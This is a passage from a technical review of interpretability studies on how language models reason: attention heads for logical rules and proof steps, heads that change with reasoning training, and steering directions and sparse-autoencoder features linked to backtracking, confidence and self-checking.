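The larger Gemma-2-27B has the same four groups, but some of its fact-processing heads affect the output directly, without going through the decision heads. It also has heads that respond to the words "and" and "or". Three-layer transformers trained on the same problem solved it almost perfectly but mixed the processing of facts with the writing of the proof. Mechanisms were therefore less neat in these small, single-task networks than in the larger models, contrary to what iteration heads might suggest.

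When Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B later have to cite the rule itself in the written proof, they reuse the rule-locating and decision heads at different positions.

### Three kinds of head in four models

Chen, Yan and colleagues ran a broader study in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (January 2026), testing Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They used 11 kinds of logical rule, some requiring one inference and some two, in prompts such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is". The models had to answer True or False immediately, again without written steps.

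When the researchers averaged out the activations for one part of the prompt at a time, they found that the facts mattered most in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. The sequence was the same when they put the expression before the facts, so it does not simply follow the order of the text.

Chen and colleagues sorted heads into three groups by their attention patterns. *Splitting heads*, in early layers, attend to the commas between clauses. *Transmission heads*, mostly in middle layers, gather information within a clause and pass it to the clause's last token. *Fact-retrieval heads*, in middle and late layers, attend from the expression or the question back to the words "True" and "False".

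A head's attention pattern doesn't prove that the model depends on it, so the researchers replaced the outputs of the top heads in each group with average values. They then measured how much this changed the difference between the probability of the right answer and that of the wrong one (right minus wrong). In Qwen3-14B, with the facts first, removing 64 fact-retrieval heads in this way lowered the difference by 0.74. Removing 64 transmission heads lowered it by 0.72, and removing 64 splitting heads lowered it by 0.39. Removing 64 random heads from outside the three groups raised it by 0.04.

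The results were less clear in the other model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing eight transmission heads cut accuracy from 60.2% to 55.2%, as did removing eight splitting heads, and removing more made almost no further difference. Mistral-7B performed much worse whether the researchers removed heads from the three groups or random heads. The attention patterns recur across families, but only the Qwen3 ablations show that the groups matter more than other heads.

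Models also seem to need the facts for longer on harder problems. Chen and colleagues found that restoring the correct truth value in the late layers of a corrupted run helped more on the kinds of problem that were harder for the model, with an average correlation of 0.45. A model may be able to compress an easy problem into a single representation early on, but have to go back to the original facts for a hard one. All of these analyses use only problems that the model got right in both the clean and the corrupted version, which was about 75% for Qwen3 but only 35% to 40% for Llama and Mistral.

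### Parallel pathways in Llama-2

When a model writes out its steps, an attention head can retrieve a result from more places, because the same result may appear in the question, an earlier step and the worked examples. Dutta and colleagues published the first detailed study of this, on Llama-2 7B, which is now mainly of historical interest.

Llama-2 7B has 32 layers, and the researchers found that its attention heads change function around the 16th. They applied the unembedding step to each head's output and checked whether the top token followed the current token anywhere in the prompt. The prompts were about invented creatures, so the model could hardly have learned in training that "lempuses are" leads to "tumpuses". Heads in the first half of the layers mostly produced word pairs typical of the training data, while heads in the second half increasingly produced pairs from the prompt.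 The heads that write each step's answer also appeared only from about layer 16 onwards.

Some of this apparent change may come from the method, a form of the logit lens, which is unreliable in early layers. However, the separate probes for links between creatures were also most accurate just before layer 16, which suggests that the change is at least partly real.

Dutta and colleagues traced attention backwards from the answer-writing heads to find where the answers came from. If the question includes "Lempuses are tumpuses", and the model has written "Max is a lempus. Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a", some heads collect "tumpus" from the question and others from the sentence the model has just written. In the first few steps, nearly everything has to come from the question. Heads read from the written steps most often where the model has to draw an inference.

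If both routes are active at once, changing the written word removes only one source of the answer, which may partly explain why models so often recover from an altered step. Some heads in the first half even supplied the right answer by taking the word from the worked examples, where it had a different role. Fewer heads did this as the solution went on.

The more serious problem for the modular account is that the heads found for inferring were also used for deciding and copying. Removing the copying heads would therefore affect the model's inferences too, contrary to the modular account. The label "copying head" mostly reflects which subtask the researcher tested first.

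Dutta and colleagues suggest that the shared heads perform a more basic operation. To infer "Max is a tumpus", a model has to match a pattern in the earlier text and copy the word that completes it, and deciding and copying require much the same operations. On this reading, the heads still specialise, but in operations like matching and copying rather than in the steps a human would list. That would be consistent with a weaker form of the modular account, in which the parts are real but none of them corresponds to a step of the written solution.

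### Heads for individual written steps

Nguyen and colleagues returned to written reasoning in May 2026 with newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B, phi-4 and three sizes of Qwen3. They used prompts to teach the models a compact notation in which, for example, "F(KB['A'], Rule4) => 'D'" means that the known fact A, under rule 4, gives D. Each decision occurs at a known token, so they could study the choice of a premise separately from the choice of a rule.

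They chose these tokens because the models' predictions were least certain there. Most of the other tokens in a solution are punctuation or follow directly from the preceding text.

One experiment studied how the model chooses a rule by moving the content of the right rule to a different rule number without changing the prompt's length. Patching heads at the token just before the rule number shows which ones help make the choice, and patching them at the text of the rule shows which ones read it.

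The top 30 heads restored nearly all of the model's normal preference when it chose a premise or a rule, and 60% to 85% when it decided whether to stop adding premises. In Llama-3.1-8B, one head accounted for over 30% of the effect on rule choice. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that choosing a rule needs so few heads because the model has already written the premise, which leaves little to decide. If so, writing down a step also makes it easier for the model to choose the next one.

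Llama-2 7B and Llama-3.1-8B both have 1,024 heads. Dutta and colleagues found that Llama-2 needed roughly 400 of them to keep over 90% of its accuracy, far more than the thirty that Nguyen and colleagues found, but the two counts measure different things. Dutta and colleagues counted all the heads that the model needs to produce a step, including those that read the prompt and keep the text grammatical, while Nguyen and colleagues counted those that carry the difference between one choice and another.

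The study confirms that few heads make each decision, but the heads for different decisions overlap in the newer models. In Llama-3.1-8B, head 24 in layer 17 helps choose both premises and rules, and two heads in layer 10 read both the content of rules and the premise the model has just selected.

The researchers ablated the top reading and decision heads by setting them to zero for the whole solution. They compared this with removing random heads and, as a stricter control, removing the same number of random heads from each layer, since damage to some layers could be worse than damage to others whatever the heads do. Accuracy on individual inference steps fell nearly to zero without the selected heads. Removing only the heads for one decision, about 1% of the total, did more harm than removing 3% at random.

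On two established logic benchmarks, phi-4's scores dropped to 35% and 41%, close to chance. In one failed solution, the model could no longer read the facts in the problem. Some of the selected heads may therefore be needed to use any information in the prompt, which would also explain the lower general-knowledge scores. The researchers acknowledge that zeroing the heads may itself have caused some of the damage.

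### Heads that change with reasoning training

Further training turns ordinary language models into reasoning models, and it may create new attention heads for reasoning. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for such heads by comparing circuits before and after this training.

Patching every connection in a network one at a time would take far too many runs, so they used an automatic method that estimates all the effects from gradients. For a connection from component u to component v, the score is

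score = (clean output of u − corrupted output of u) · average gradient at the input of v

The gradient measures how much a slight change in v's input would change the model's final output. The method averages the gradient over a series of blends between the corrupted and the clean prompt, because a gradient at a single point can be misleading. The researchers kept the connections with the highest scores and counted a head as "emergent" if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the original model's.

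In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, the original circuit for competition problems had 56 attention heads. Training on another model's reasoning traces added 32 to 34 heads, most of which stayed in the circuit. Reinforcement learning added about 20, and heads entered and left the circuit during training as the reward rose and fell. This suggests that training on traces builds up new routes, while reinforcement learning tries out changes to existing ones.

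In each comparison for the trained model, the clean prompt contained the opening of a reasoning trace, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", and the corrupted prompt contained the original model's more formal opening. A head that distinguishes the two styles could therefore enter the circuit without contributing to the mathematics.

The results of ablation, which should settle this, are inconsistent. Park and colleagues set five to ten heads to zero in two models trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the percentage of problems the models solved from two math competitions, AIME 2024 and the easier AMC.

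| Heads removed | 1.5B, AIME | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Emergent heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Heads found only in the original model's circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Heads from a circuit for trivia questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

In the smaller model, removing the emergent heads lowered both scores, but removing heads from the original circuit did more damage on AMC. In the larger model, removing the emergent heads raised the AIME score by 13 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a drop from 30.0 to 26.6 is one problem. The most informative control was removing the trivia heads, which destroyed the smaller model's ability to do mathematics. A large drop after zeroing a few heads is therefore poor evidence that those heads are for reasoning.

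Park and colleagues also tried a gentler test on the 1.5B model, replacing heads' outputs with averages. The AMC score fell from about 60 to about 50 whether they did this to five emergent heads or five original ones, so the test showed no clear difference between the groups.

They then adjusted the strength of some heads in the original maths model that had emerged during reinforcement learning. Halving the heads' output cut the AIME score from 13.3 to 3.3 and raised the score on MATH, another benchmark, from 56 to 63. Increasing their output by 30% also cut AIME to 3.3 and raised MATH to about 60. If the heads supplied a particular skill, strengthening and weakening them should have opposite effects.

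Qwen3-8B allows a cleaner comparison because users can switch its written reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Park and colleagues found no heads that were active only with reasoning switched on. Switching it off brought many more heads into the circuit, and removing some of these raised the AIME 2024 score from 30.0 to 36.6 but lowered the AMC score from 67.4 to 61.4. The extra heads may partly compensate for the missing steps by retrieving, within one pass, information the model would otherwise have written down.

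Training may instead change how existing heads distribute their attention. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan et al., 2025) studies *receiver heads*, which concentrate on a few sentences of a long reasoning trace. It compares a reasoning model with the base version of Qwen-14B on the same traces, using the 16 heads with the most uneven attention in each. The sentences that attracted the most attention received 1.8 times as much in the reasoning model as in the base model, and those that attracted little received even less.

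Such heads could help in a trace of several hundred sentences, where most of the text is no longer relevant and a later step has to find the few results that still are. However, the researchers saw no such difference between a reasoning version of Llama-8B and its base model, and they call the conclusion tenuous. Attention patterns alone also don't show whether the model's accuracy depends on this concentration.

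### Fixed part or changing role?

An attention head's matrices are the same for every prompt, but its query and keys depend on the residual stream, which differs between prompts and between tokens. The prompt determines which match the head makes, among the kinds its matrices allow. Head 24 in layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B can therefore help choose a premise at one token and a rule a few tokens later.

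The heads keep the same roles within a family of similar problems. Nguyen and colleagues found the same trend in the compact notation and in two formats closer to ordinary prose, and ablating the heads lowered performance on benchmarks they had not used to find them. Rule-locating heads also perform the same task again at a new position later in a proof.

The worked examples in the prompt can also affect the choice of step. In some of Nguyen and colleagues' prompts, the examples covered all the facts at one level before going deeper, and in others they followed one line of reasoning to its end. A few heads were sensitive to this difference, but the effect was weaker and varied between models and formats. The broad strategy of a solution seems less localised than the individual choices within it.

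"Rule-selection head" is therefore best read as describing a role in a certain kind of problem. The description supports predictions about similar problems, but nobody has shown that the head that selects rule 4 in a logic puzzle also selects multiplication after the 21. A direct test would take the heads found in logic puzzles, use their queries and keys to predict what they should fetch in a written arithmetic solution, and then patch them there.

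## How models decide to backtrack, check or stop

Suppose a reasoning model has worked through (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 and written "So the answer is 49." It could then end its reasoning, check the calculation, or write "Wait" and try another approach. The problem gives little guidance about which to do, whereas a logic puzzle largely determines which rule a model picks. If a mechanism makes the choice here, it probably depends on something else, such as how doubtful the answer is.

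In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) counted how often models propose an answer while reasoning. They call a sentence an *answer proposal* if it gives an answer and the model could plausibly stop soon afterwards. They collected about 9,400 traces from three open models with 32 billion parameters: Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The models made about eight proposals per trace overall. About 87% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, and even when the answer never changed, the models made five to nine proposals on average.

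A backtracking word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" followed 52% to 62% of proposals in the middle of a trace, but less than 2% of final proposals. The probability of such a word is therefore a convenient measure of what the model will do next. However, it measures only word choice, since a model can write "Wait" and then repeat what it has just done.

### A direction for backtracking

Most experiments on this choice use steering vectors, which researchers usually compute as a *difference of means*:

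v = average activation where the behaviour occurs − average activation at comparison positions

For example, if activations had two numbers each and averaged (3, 1) where the model backtracks and (1, 1) elsewhere, the difference vector v would be (2, 0). Subtracting cancels whatever the two sets of positions have in common but leaves every systematic difference, including ones the experimenter doesn't care about, such as how late in the trace the positions are.

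*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) used this method on three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The models solved 500 tasks, and GPT-4o labelled each part of their reasoning by its function. The researchers then computed vectors for several behaviours, including backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing an example. For each behaviour, they averaged the model's activations over the labelled passages and the token just before each one, then subtracted the average over all the traces.

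They chose a layer by using gradients to estimate how much adding the vector there would change the next token. The estimated effect was largest in the middle layers. On 50 new tasks, adding a vector made the model backtrack, express uncertainty or test examples more often, and subtracting it made the model do so less often.

This shows that researchers can control the behaviour, but there are at least three possible explanations for why the vector works. It may make the model more likely to write a word such as "Wait", after which the model continues as text usually does after that word. The vector may also represent something that accompanies backtracking in the data but that the model doesn't normally use to decide whether to backtrack. Or it may represent a quantity, such as doubt, that the model computes and uses to select its next move. Venhoff and colleagues' averages include the backtracking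 passages themselves, so their experiment can't rule out the first explanation.

### Is it only the word "Wait"?

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) computed vectors from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's activations at different distances from the start of a backtracking passage. Vectors from 8 to 13 tokens before the passage, usually at the beginning of the previous sentence, worked best and caused more backtracking than vectors from the point where it starts.

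The researchers also applied the unembedding step to the vectors to see whether they directly promoted "wait" or "but". Some vectors from later layers did, but they were less effective for steering. One of the most effective vectors, from layer 10, did not directly promote either word. Later layers must still turn it into a "Wait", but they would also have to do this for a real input to the decision to backtrack.

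They measured backtracking as the share of output words that were "wait" or "hmm". Adding random noise to the activations also raised this share, though much less than the vector did. Part of the vector's effect may therefore be a general response to disturbed activations.

The word "wait" and the behaviour associated with it can also occur separately. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied the same model with a *crosscoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for two models. They estimated how each of 32,768 features affected the probability of "wait" just before the model wrote it. They then steered the model with the 50 features that raised this probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

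Many of the features that raised the probability of "Wait" just produced strings like "WaitWait...", and subtracting them made the word disappear. They seem to promote the word itself. But some features that lowered the probability changed the reasoning, for example by sending the model back to the start of the problem or making it express uncertainty. An experimenter who only counted "Wait" would misjudge both groups.

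The examples come from a single problem about primes, and the steered text was sometimes close to nonsense. On 100 competition-style problems, the researchers steered with four of the features for the first 100 tokens. All four made the solutions 21% to 45% longer. More restarting did not generally improve accuracy, which stayed close to its original 81% with three of the features and fell to 61% with the fourth.

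### Confidence as an input

Computing the direction from text with no backtracking is one way to rule out that it merely makes the word "Wait" more likely. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) did this for Qwen3-8B using a guessing game. In each conversation, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 of these conversations, and the researchers recorded Qwen's activations on them.

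Researchers found a direction in the model's activations that they call the *value axis*, which they think represents how likely the model's current approach is to succeed. To calculate it, they looked at the first new paragraph after the player had discovered the rule. They subtracted the average activation before the dash from the average after it, when success was certain.

On AIME problems, activations were lower on this axis in traces with backtracking, and they dropped sharply just before the model backtracked. Pushing activations up the axis reduced backtracking, and pushing them down increased it. The same steering affected whether the model judged a partial solution likely to be correct. The effect reversed when the researchers asked whether the solution was incorrect, so steering along the axis doesn't just push the model towards answering "yes".

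Cheng and colleagues tested the link between confidence and backtracking in more detail. After each answer the model proposed, they added an unfinished sentence for it to complete with its confidence from 0 to 9. They averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, so a 60% chance of "8" and a 40% chance of "9" would count as 8.4. They used the difference in mean activations between high- and low-confidence proposals as a *confidence direction*.

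For comparison, they computed a *commitment direction* by subtracting the average activation at mid-trace proposals from the average at final proposals. They then steered with each direction at a single token. The table shows the difference between the effects of positive and negative steering.

| Model | Direction | Change in probability of a backtracking word | Change in stated confidence (0 to 9) |
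|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | confidence | 0.585 | 4.72 |
| Olmo 3 32B | commitment | 0.556 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 32B | confidence | 0.645 | 4.29 |
| Qwen 3 32B | commitment | 0.641 | 1.22 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | confidence | 0.744 | 6.09 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | commitment | 0.814 | 0.56 |

The confidence direction affected backtracking about as much as the commitment direction, which is computed from the choice itself, but the commitment direction had little effect on stated confidence. The two directions are nearly at right angles. In Olmo, the unembedding step links the confidence direction to words such as "flawless" and "questionable", and the commitment direction to "However", "But" and the marker that ends the reasoning. The commitment direction therefore seems to act closer to the choice of words.

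As a further control, the researchers computed a direction that separates proposals with a high probability of a backtracking word from those with a low one. It steered backtracking better than any other direction they tested, but it changed stated confidence by only 0.4 to 1.1 points. The confidence direction must therefore contain more than a prediction of the next word.

The other control was for position in the trace, because confidence tends to rise as a trace goes on. The researchers recomputed the direction from high- and low-confidence proposals at similar points in their traces. This removed 83% of the difference in position but kept 89% of the effect on backtracking.

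### Steering over a whole trace

The effect lasts beyond the next word. When Cheng and colleagues kept steering towards confidence after a mid-trace proposal, the rest of the trace was about 1,300 tokens shorter and had 4.2 fewer proposals. Steering towards doubt made it about 2,500 tokens longer and added 4.8 proposals. Accuracy changed little in either case.

Weak steering towards confidence from the start shortened traces by 8% to 20%, but it was riskier on hard problems. Olmo's accuracy on AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. When steering began after 5,000 tokens, Olmo scored 79.2%, but the average reduction in length across the benchmarks fell by about half. Doubt seems more useful early on, while the model is still choosing an approach.

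Confident wording in the reasoning text can also affect what a model does next. Adding a confident sentence after a proposal made all three models more likely to end their reasoning soon afterwards, and did so more effectively than steering at one token. But replacing the proposal itself with a more confident sentence hardly changed the probability of a backtracking word in two of the three models.

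### Do models use this direction without steering?

Steering may push activations beyond their normal range, so Cheng and colleagues also looked at unsteered traces. The correlation between stated confidence and whether the model stopped was 0.15. This is weak even compared with the maximum possible correlation of about 0.59, which is limited because far more proposals occur in the middle of a trace than at the end. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the correlation was 0.01.

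In two of the models, Olmo and Qwen, the activations predicted stopping better than stated confidence did. The test set had equal numbers of final and mid-trace proposals from most benchmarks. On this set, an activation's position along the confidence direction correlated with stopping at 0.49 for Olmo and 0.64 for Qwen, compared with 0.33 and 0.26 for stated confidence.

In the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, the correlation was zero, although position along the confidence direction still predicted the probability of a backtracking word. Steering with that direction also changed this probability more in this model than in the others. A direction can therefore be very effective for steering even when it is a poor predictor of when the model will stop by itself.

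Models also sometimes stop without much confidence, after writing that they have already spent a long time on the problem. Cheng and colleagues suggest that high confidence may be enough to make a model commit to an answer but isn't always necessary.

Jiang and colleagues moved activations along the value axis without adding a vector. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", which moved the word's activations up the axis. When told to use that word in function and variable names, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they did under positive steering. Control words had no such effect. This suggests that changes along the axis can affect behavior without direct steering, although the training may have changed other things too.

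A more direct test would hold each activation's position along the confidence direction at its average value while the model writes normally. If the model uses this direction to decide whether to backtrack, doubtful answers should no longer lead to more backtracking than confident ones. If the direction only correlates with the decision, that difference should remain mostly unchanged.

### What reasoning training adds

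Ward and colleagues also computed their backtracking vector from Llama-3.1-8B, the reasoning model's base model, by running it on the reasoning model's traces and recording its activations. The two models' vectors were similar, with a cosine of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no similarity. The base model's vector caused backtracking in the reasoning model about as well as the reasoning model's own vector did. Neither vector caused backtracking in the base model.

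So the base model already represents something that precedes backtracking, but doesn't backtrack in response. The researchers don't know what the direction represents. It is active throughout the text and doesn't reliably predict when the reasoning model will backtrack, so they suspect it is one of several signals involved.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked how much of a reasoning model's advantage comes from learning when to use skills the base model already has. They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they then trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step.

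The resulting *hybrid model* writes with the base model but uses the reasoning model as a guide:

1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
2. If they disagree, the autoencoder identifies the category from the reasoning model's activations.
3. The hybrid adds the vector for that category to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token.

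The researchers measured the share of the performance gap that this closed:

share recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

The table gives results on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Base model | How developers trained the reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
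| Qwen2.5-32B | reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | another model's traces | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | another model's traces | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | traces, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Across three benchmarks, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the four models trained only by reinforcement learning and about 11% for the other five, one of which had both kinds of training. In the reinforcement learning pairs, the hybrids steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens.

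This makes sense because reinforcement learning rewards a model's own successful attempts, so it tends to strengthen abilities the model already has. A model trained on another model's traces may have to imitate steps it could not produce before.

The timing and the choice of category both mattered. In two reinforcement learning pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Choosing categories at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions removed the benefit for the smaller model but still recovered 28% of the gap for the larger one.

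These results support the idea that reinforcement learning trains a controller over existing skills, but they don't show where the controller is. The hybrid has to run the whole reasoning model at every token to decide when to steer. A disagreement between the models may itself indicate that the base model is about to make a mistake, which is information beyond the choice of category. The researchers reasonably argue that a few vectors used on a small share of tokens couldn't supply the answers, but the reasoning model may still be providing more than a "check now" signal.

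The researchers acknowledge that the low recovery for the other models could also reflect a limitation of the vectors. However, it fits Ward and colleagues' results, which include the same Llama pair. The base model in that pair has a signal that precedes backtracking, but neither study could make it reason like the trained model by steering it. In this case, training on traces seems to have attached a new behaviour to an existing signal, rather than only teaching the model when to use a behaviour it already had.

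Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, looked for the controller's effects on whole traces. They recorded one activation per sentence and fitted a statistical model that divides a trace into a few internal states. Each state has its own rule for how activations change from one sentence to the next. They also used the statistical model to estimate the probability of switching between states.

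In all four pairs compared, the reasoning model switched states more selectively than the base model, meaning that its next state depended more on its current one. Despite the paper's title, the states became clearly more persistent only in the Llama pair, where the chance of staying in the same state rose from 0.70 to 0.82. In the other pairs, that chance changed by 0.05 or less.

When the researchers shuffled the state labels, their statistical model predicted the next activation less accurately. This supports their description of the traces but doesn't show that the network uses these states. Their transplant experiment is better causal evidence, because adding the reasoning models' dynamics to base models improved performance on difficult problems. But all the reasoning models had trained on traces at some stage, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from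 the effect of that training.

### Attention heads for checking

Steering a direction doesn't identify the components that perform a check. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) identified some of these components in a 3-billion-parameter model they had trained by reinforcement learning on a number game. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tries different combinations, writing "(not 28)" after each failure and "(this works)" after 40 * 14 / 20. The decision therefore occurs at a known token, where the model writes either "not" or "this".

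To check a result, the model has to compare it with the target in the prompt. When a solution was correct, 33 of the model's 576 attention heads gave the target at least 10% of their attention. Disabling all 33, or just three of them in layer 17, almost always prevented the model from accepting correct solutions, so it kept trying combinations.

The heads also activate feed-forward neurons whose outputs point towards words such as "success". Disabling those neurons made the model less certain but didn't stop it from writing "this", so they only partly account for the verdict. The check does need input from the heads. Removing them changes both the verdict and what the model does next, which is good evidence that this input affects control flow.

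The result is less clear-cut in other models. In the base model, disabling the 33 heads had a similar effect, but the same three heads were only partly responsible. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the researchers had to disable 351 of 1,920 heads, and even then the model usually rejected the correct solution at first and accepted it after rechecking. The game is also unusually easy to check because the prompt gives the target, while most problems don't state the answer in advance.

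### Attention heads for changing course

In *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads involved in a broader set of behaviours. They divided reasoning into *linear* steps, which continue the solution, and *non-linear* steps, such as checking or backtracking. They labelled a step non-linear if it contained a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". They trained a probe for every head in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to identify the type of step from the head's activation at the end of the step.

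Some probes were more than 85% accurate, while probes on randomly chosen tokens did little better than chance. The researchers steered the 7% of heads whose probes were most accurate, using each head's average activation over non-linear steps. Subtracting this average led to fewer non-linear steps, and adding it led to more. On one problem, the model took 17 steps without steering, 12 when they subtracted the average and 45 when they added it. It reached the correct answer all three times.

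Steering the 7% of heads with the least accurate probes hardly changed the number of steps, so the effect depends on which heads the researchers steer. However, the accurate heads were more common in deeper layers, so part of the difference may come from layer depth. Steering random heads from the same layers would test this.

These heads may also record what kind of step the model has just taken without normally selecting the next one, even though steering them changes what follows. It is hard to tell because the labels depend on words such as "Wait", and the probes read the activations after the model has written those words.

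### Backtracking without written text

A model that doesn't write out its reasoning can also change its answer. Huginn, an open model with 3.5 billion parameters, passes its activations through the same four layers many times before producing a token. Its developers varied the number of repetitions during training, so researchers can stop it after any repetition and read the answer it would give.

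Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, tracked which answer Huginn favoured over 30 repetitions on 260 multiple-choice questions. They counted a case as backtracking if one answer led for at least three repetitions in a row and a different one later took over, led for at least three, and was the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. For example, when asked what starfish are classified as, Huginn first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

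In 72% of these switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but 33% is fairer because their percentages cover only the three wrong options. The new answer was correct in 52% of cases. Huginn also took 54% more repetitions to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were unrelated to the question.

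Cui and Ye interpret this as search followed by error correction, and they report higher accuracy in cases with backtracking than in those without. But the leading answer could also change without a controller that detects errors and decides to backtrack. The early repetitions may favour an answer because it resembles the question, and later ones may gradually add information that favours another. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to find a signal that precedes the switch and show that removing it prevents the switch.

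*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examined Huginn's activations on arithmetic problems and found little sign that the model works through a series of steps internally. Repeating its layers more times did not make it as accurate as writing out the steps. Choosing among four given answers may be easier for repeated layers, because the model only has to compare options already in the prompt.

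## Features that mark kinds of reasoning step

Venhoff and colleagues had to label the passages where a model backtracked before they could compute a direction for backtracking, so their method can only find behaviours that researchers already have in mind. The composition hypothesis is broader, since the features a model reuses might include some for kinds of reasoning step, such as recalling a formula or drawing a conclusion. Sparse autoencoders learn features without labels, so they could reveal kinds of step that no one thought to look for. Researchers still have to decide which of the features are about reasoning, and this has turned out to be harder than learning the features.

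### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The first turns an activation x into a long list f of feature strengths, and the second turns the list back into an approximate activation x̂:

f = ReLU(Ax + a)

x̂ = Df + b

Each column of the matrix D is one feature's direction, d₁, d₂ and so on. Training adjusts A, D, a and b to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

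The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the penalty on active features, weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise lower it just by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained an autoencoder of this kind on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using a billion tokens, half from ordinary chats and half from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. The autoencoder represents activations of 4,096 numbers using a dictionary of 65,536 features, of which about 85 are active at a time. It reproduces 84% of the variance in the activations, so an analysis of the features misses anything in the other 16%.

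### Scoring features by reasoning words

Galichin and colleagues first looked for words that were much more frequent in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces than in ordinary written solutions to the same problems. After removing words that are common in books, they chose ten that suggest doubt, exploration or reflection.

Their *ReasonScore* measures how strongly a feature favours the text around these words, from two tokens before to three tokens after:

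score = (share of activation near the words) · H^0.7 − (share of activation elsewhere)

A feature's share is its average activation divided by the total for all features. H is the entropy of the feature's activation over the ten words. H is 1 if the feature is equally active around all ten and 0 if it is active around only one.

The score favours features that aren't tied to a single word. Suppose two features each have a share of 0.40% near the words and 0.10% elsewhere (invented values). The first is equally active around all ten words and scores 0.30%. The second is active around only two of them, so H is about 0.30 and the score drops to 0.07%.

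The researchers inspected the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to mark uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They steered the model with each of these at twice its maximum normal strength. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by majority vote over four attempts, with the average length of the reasoning in thousands of tokens in brackets. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

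| Feature strengthened | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 (12.4) | 93.2 (3.9) | 50.0 (7.9) |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7 (12.0) | 95.0 (3.6) | 53.0 (7.5) |
| 25953 (exploration) | 60.0 (12.8) | 94.2 (4.2) | 53.0 (8.1) |
| 4395 (reflection) | 56.7 (14.7) | 95.4 (4.1) | 52.0 (8.5) |
| 3942 (chosen for short answers) | 56.7 (11.1) | 93.0 (3.4) | 46.5 (6.7) |

The gains are less impressive than they look. Galichin and colleagues fully tested ten features and chose nine of them because they had done best on MATH500, so the selection partly explains the MATH500 scores. The largest gain, on AIME, was four problems out of 30. They also compared every feature with the same unsteered run, so if that run scored a little low by chance, every feature would look helpful. The table doesn't include randomly chosen features steered at the same strength for comparison.

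The researchers conclude that strengthening reasoning features prolongs the model's thinking and improves its answers. But strengthening the uncertainty feature with the largest AIME gain slightly shortened the reasoning on all three benchmarks, so longer thinking doesn't explain that gain.

They also tested whether the features exist before reasoning training. They trained an autoencoder on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, using ordinary text, then continued its training with the reasoning model, reasoning text, or both. They counted a feature as present if the resulting autoencoder had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. None of the 46 features was present before the continued training, and only 4% were present after the switch to reasoning text alone. After switching both the model and the text, 51% to 60% were present, depending on which was switched first.

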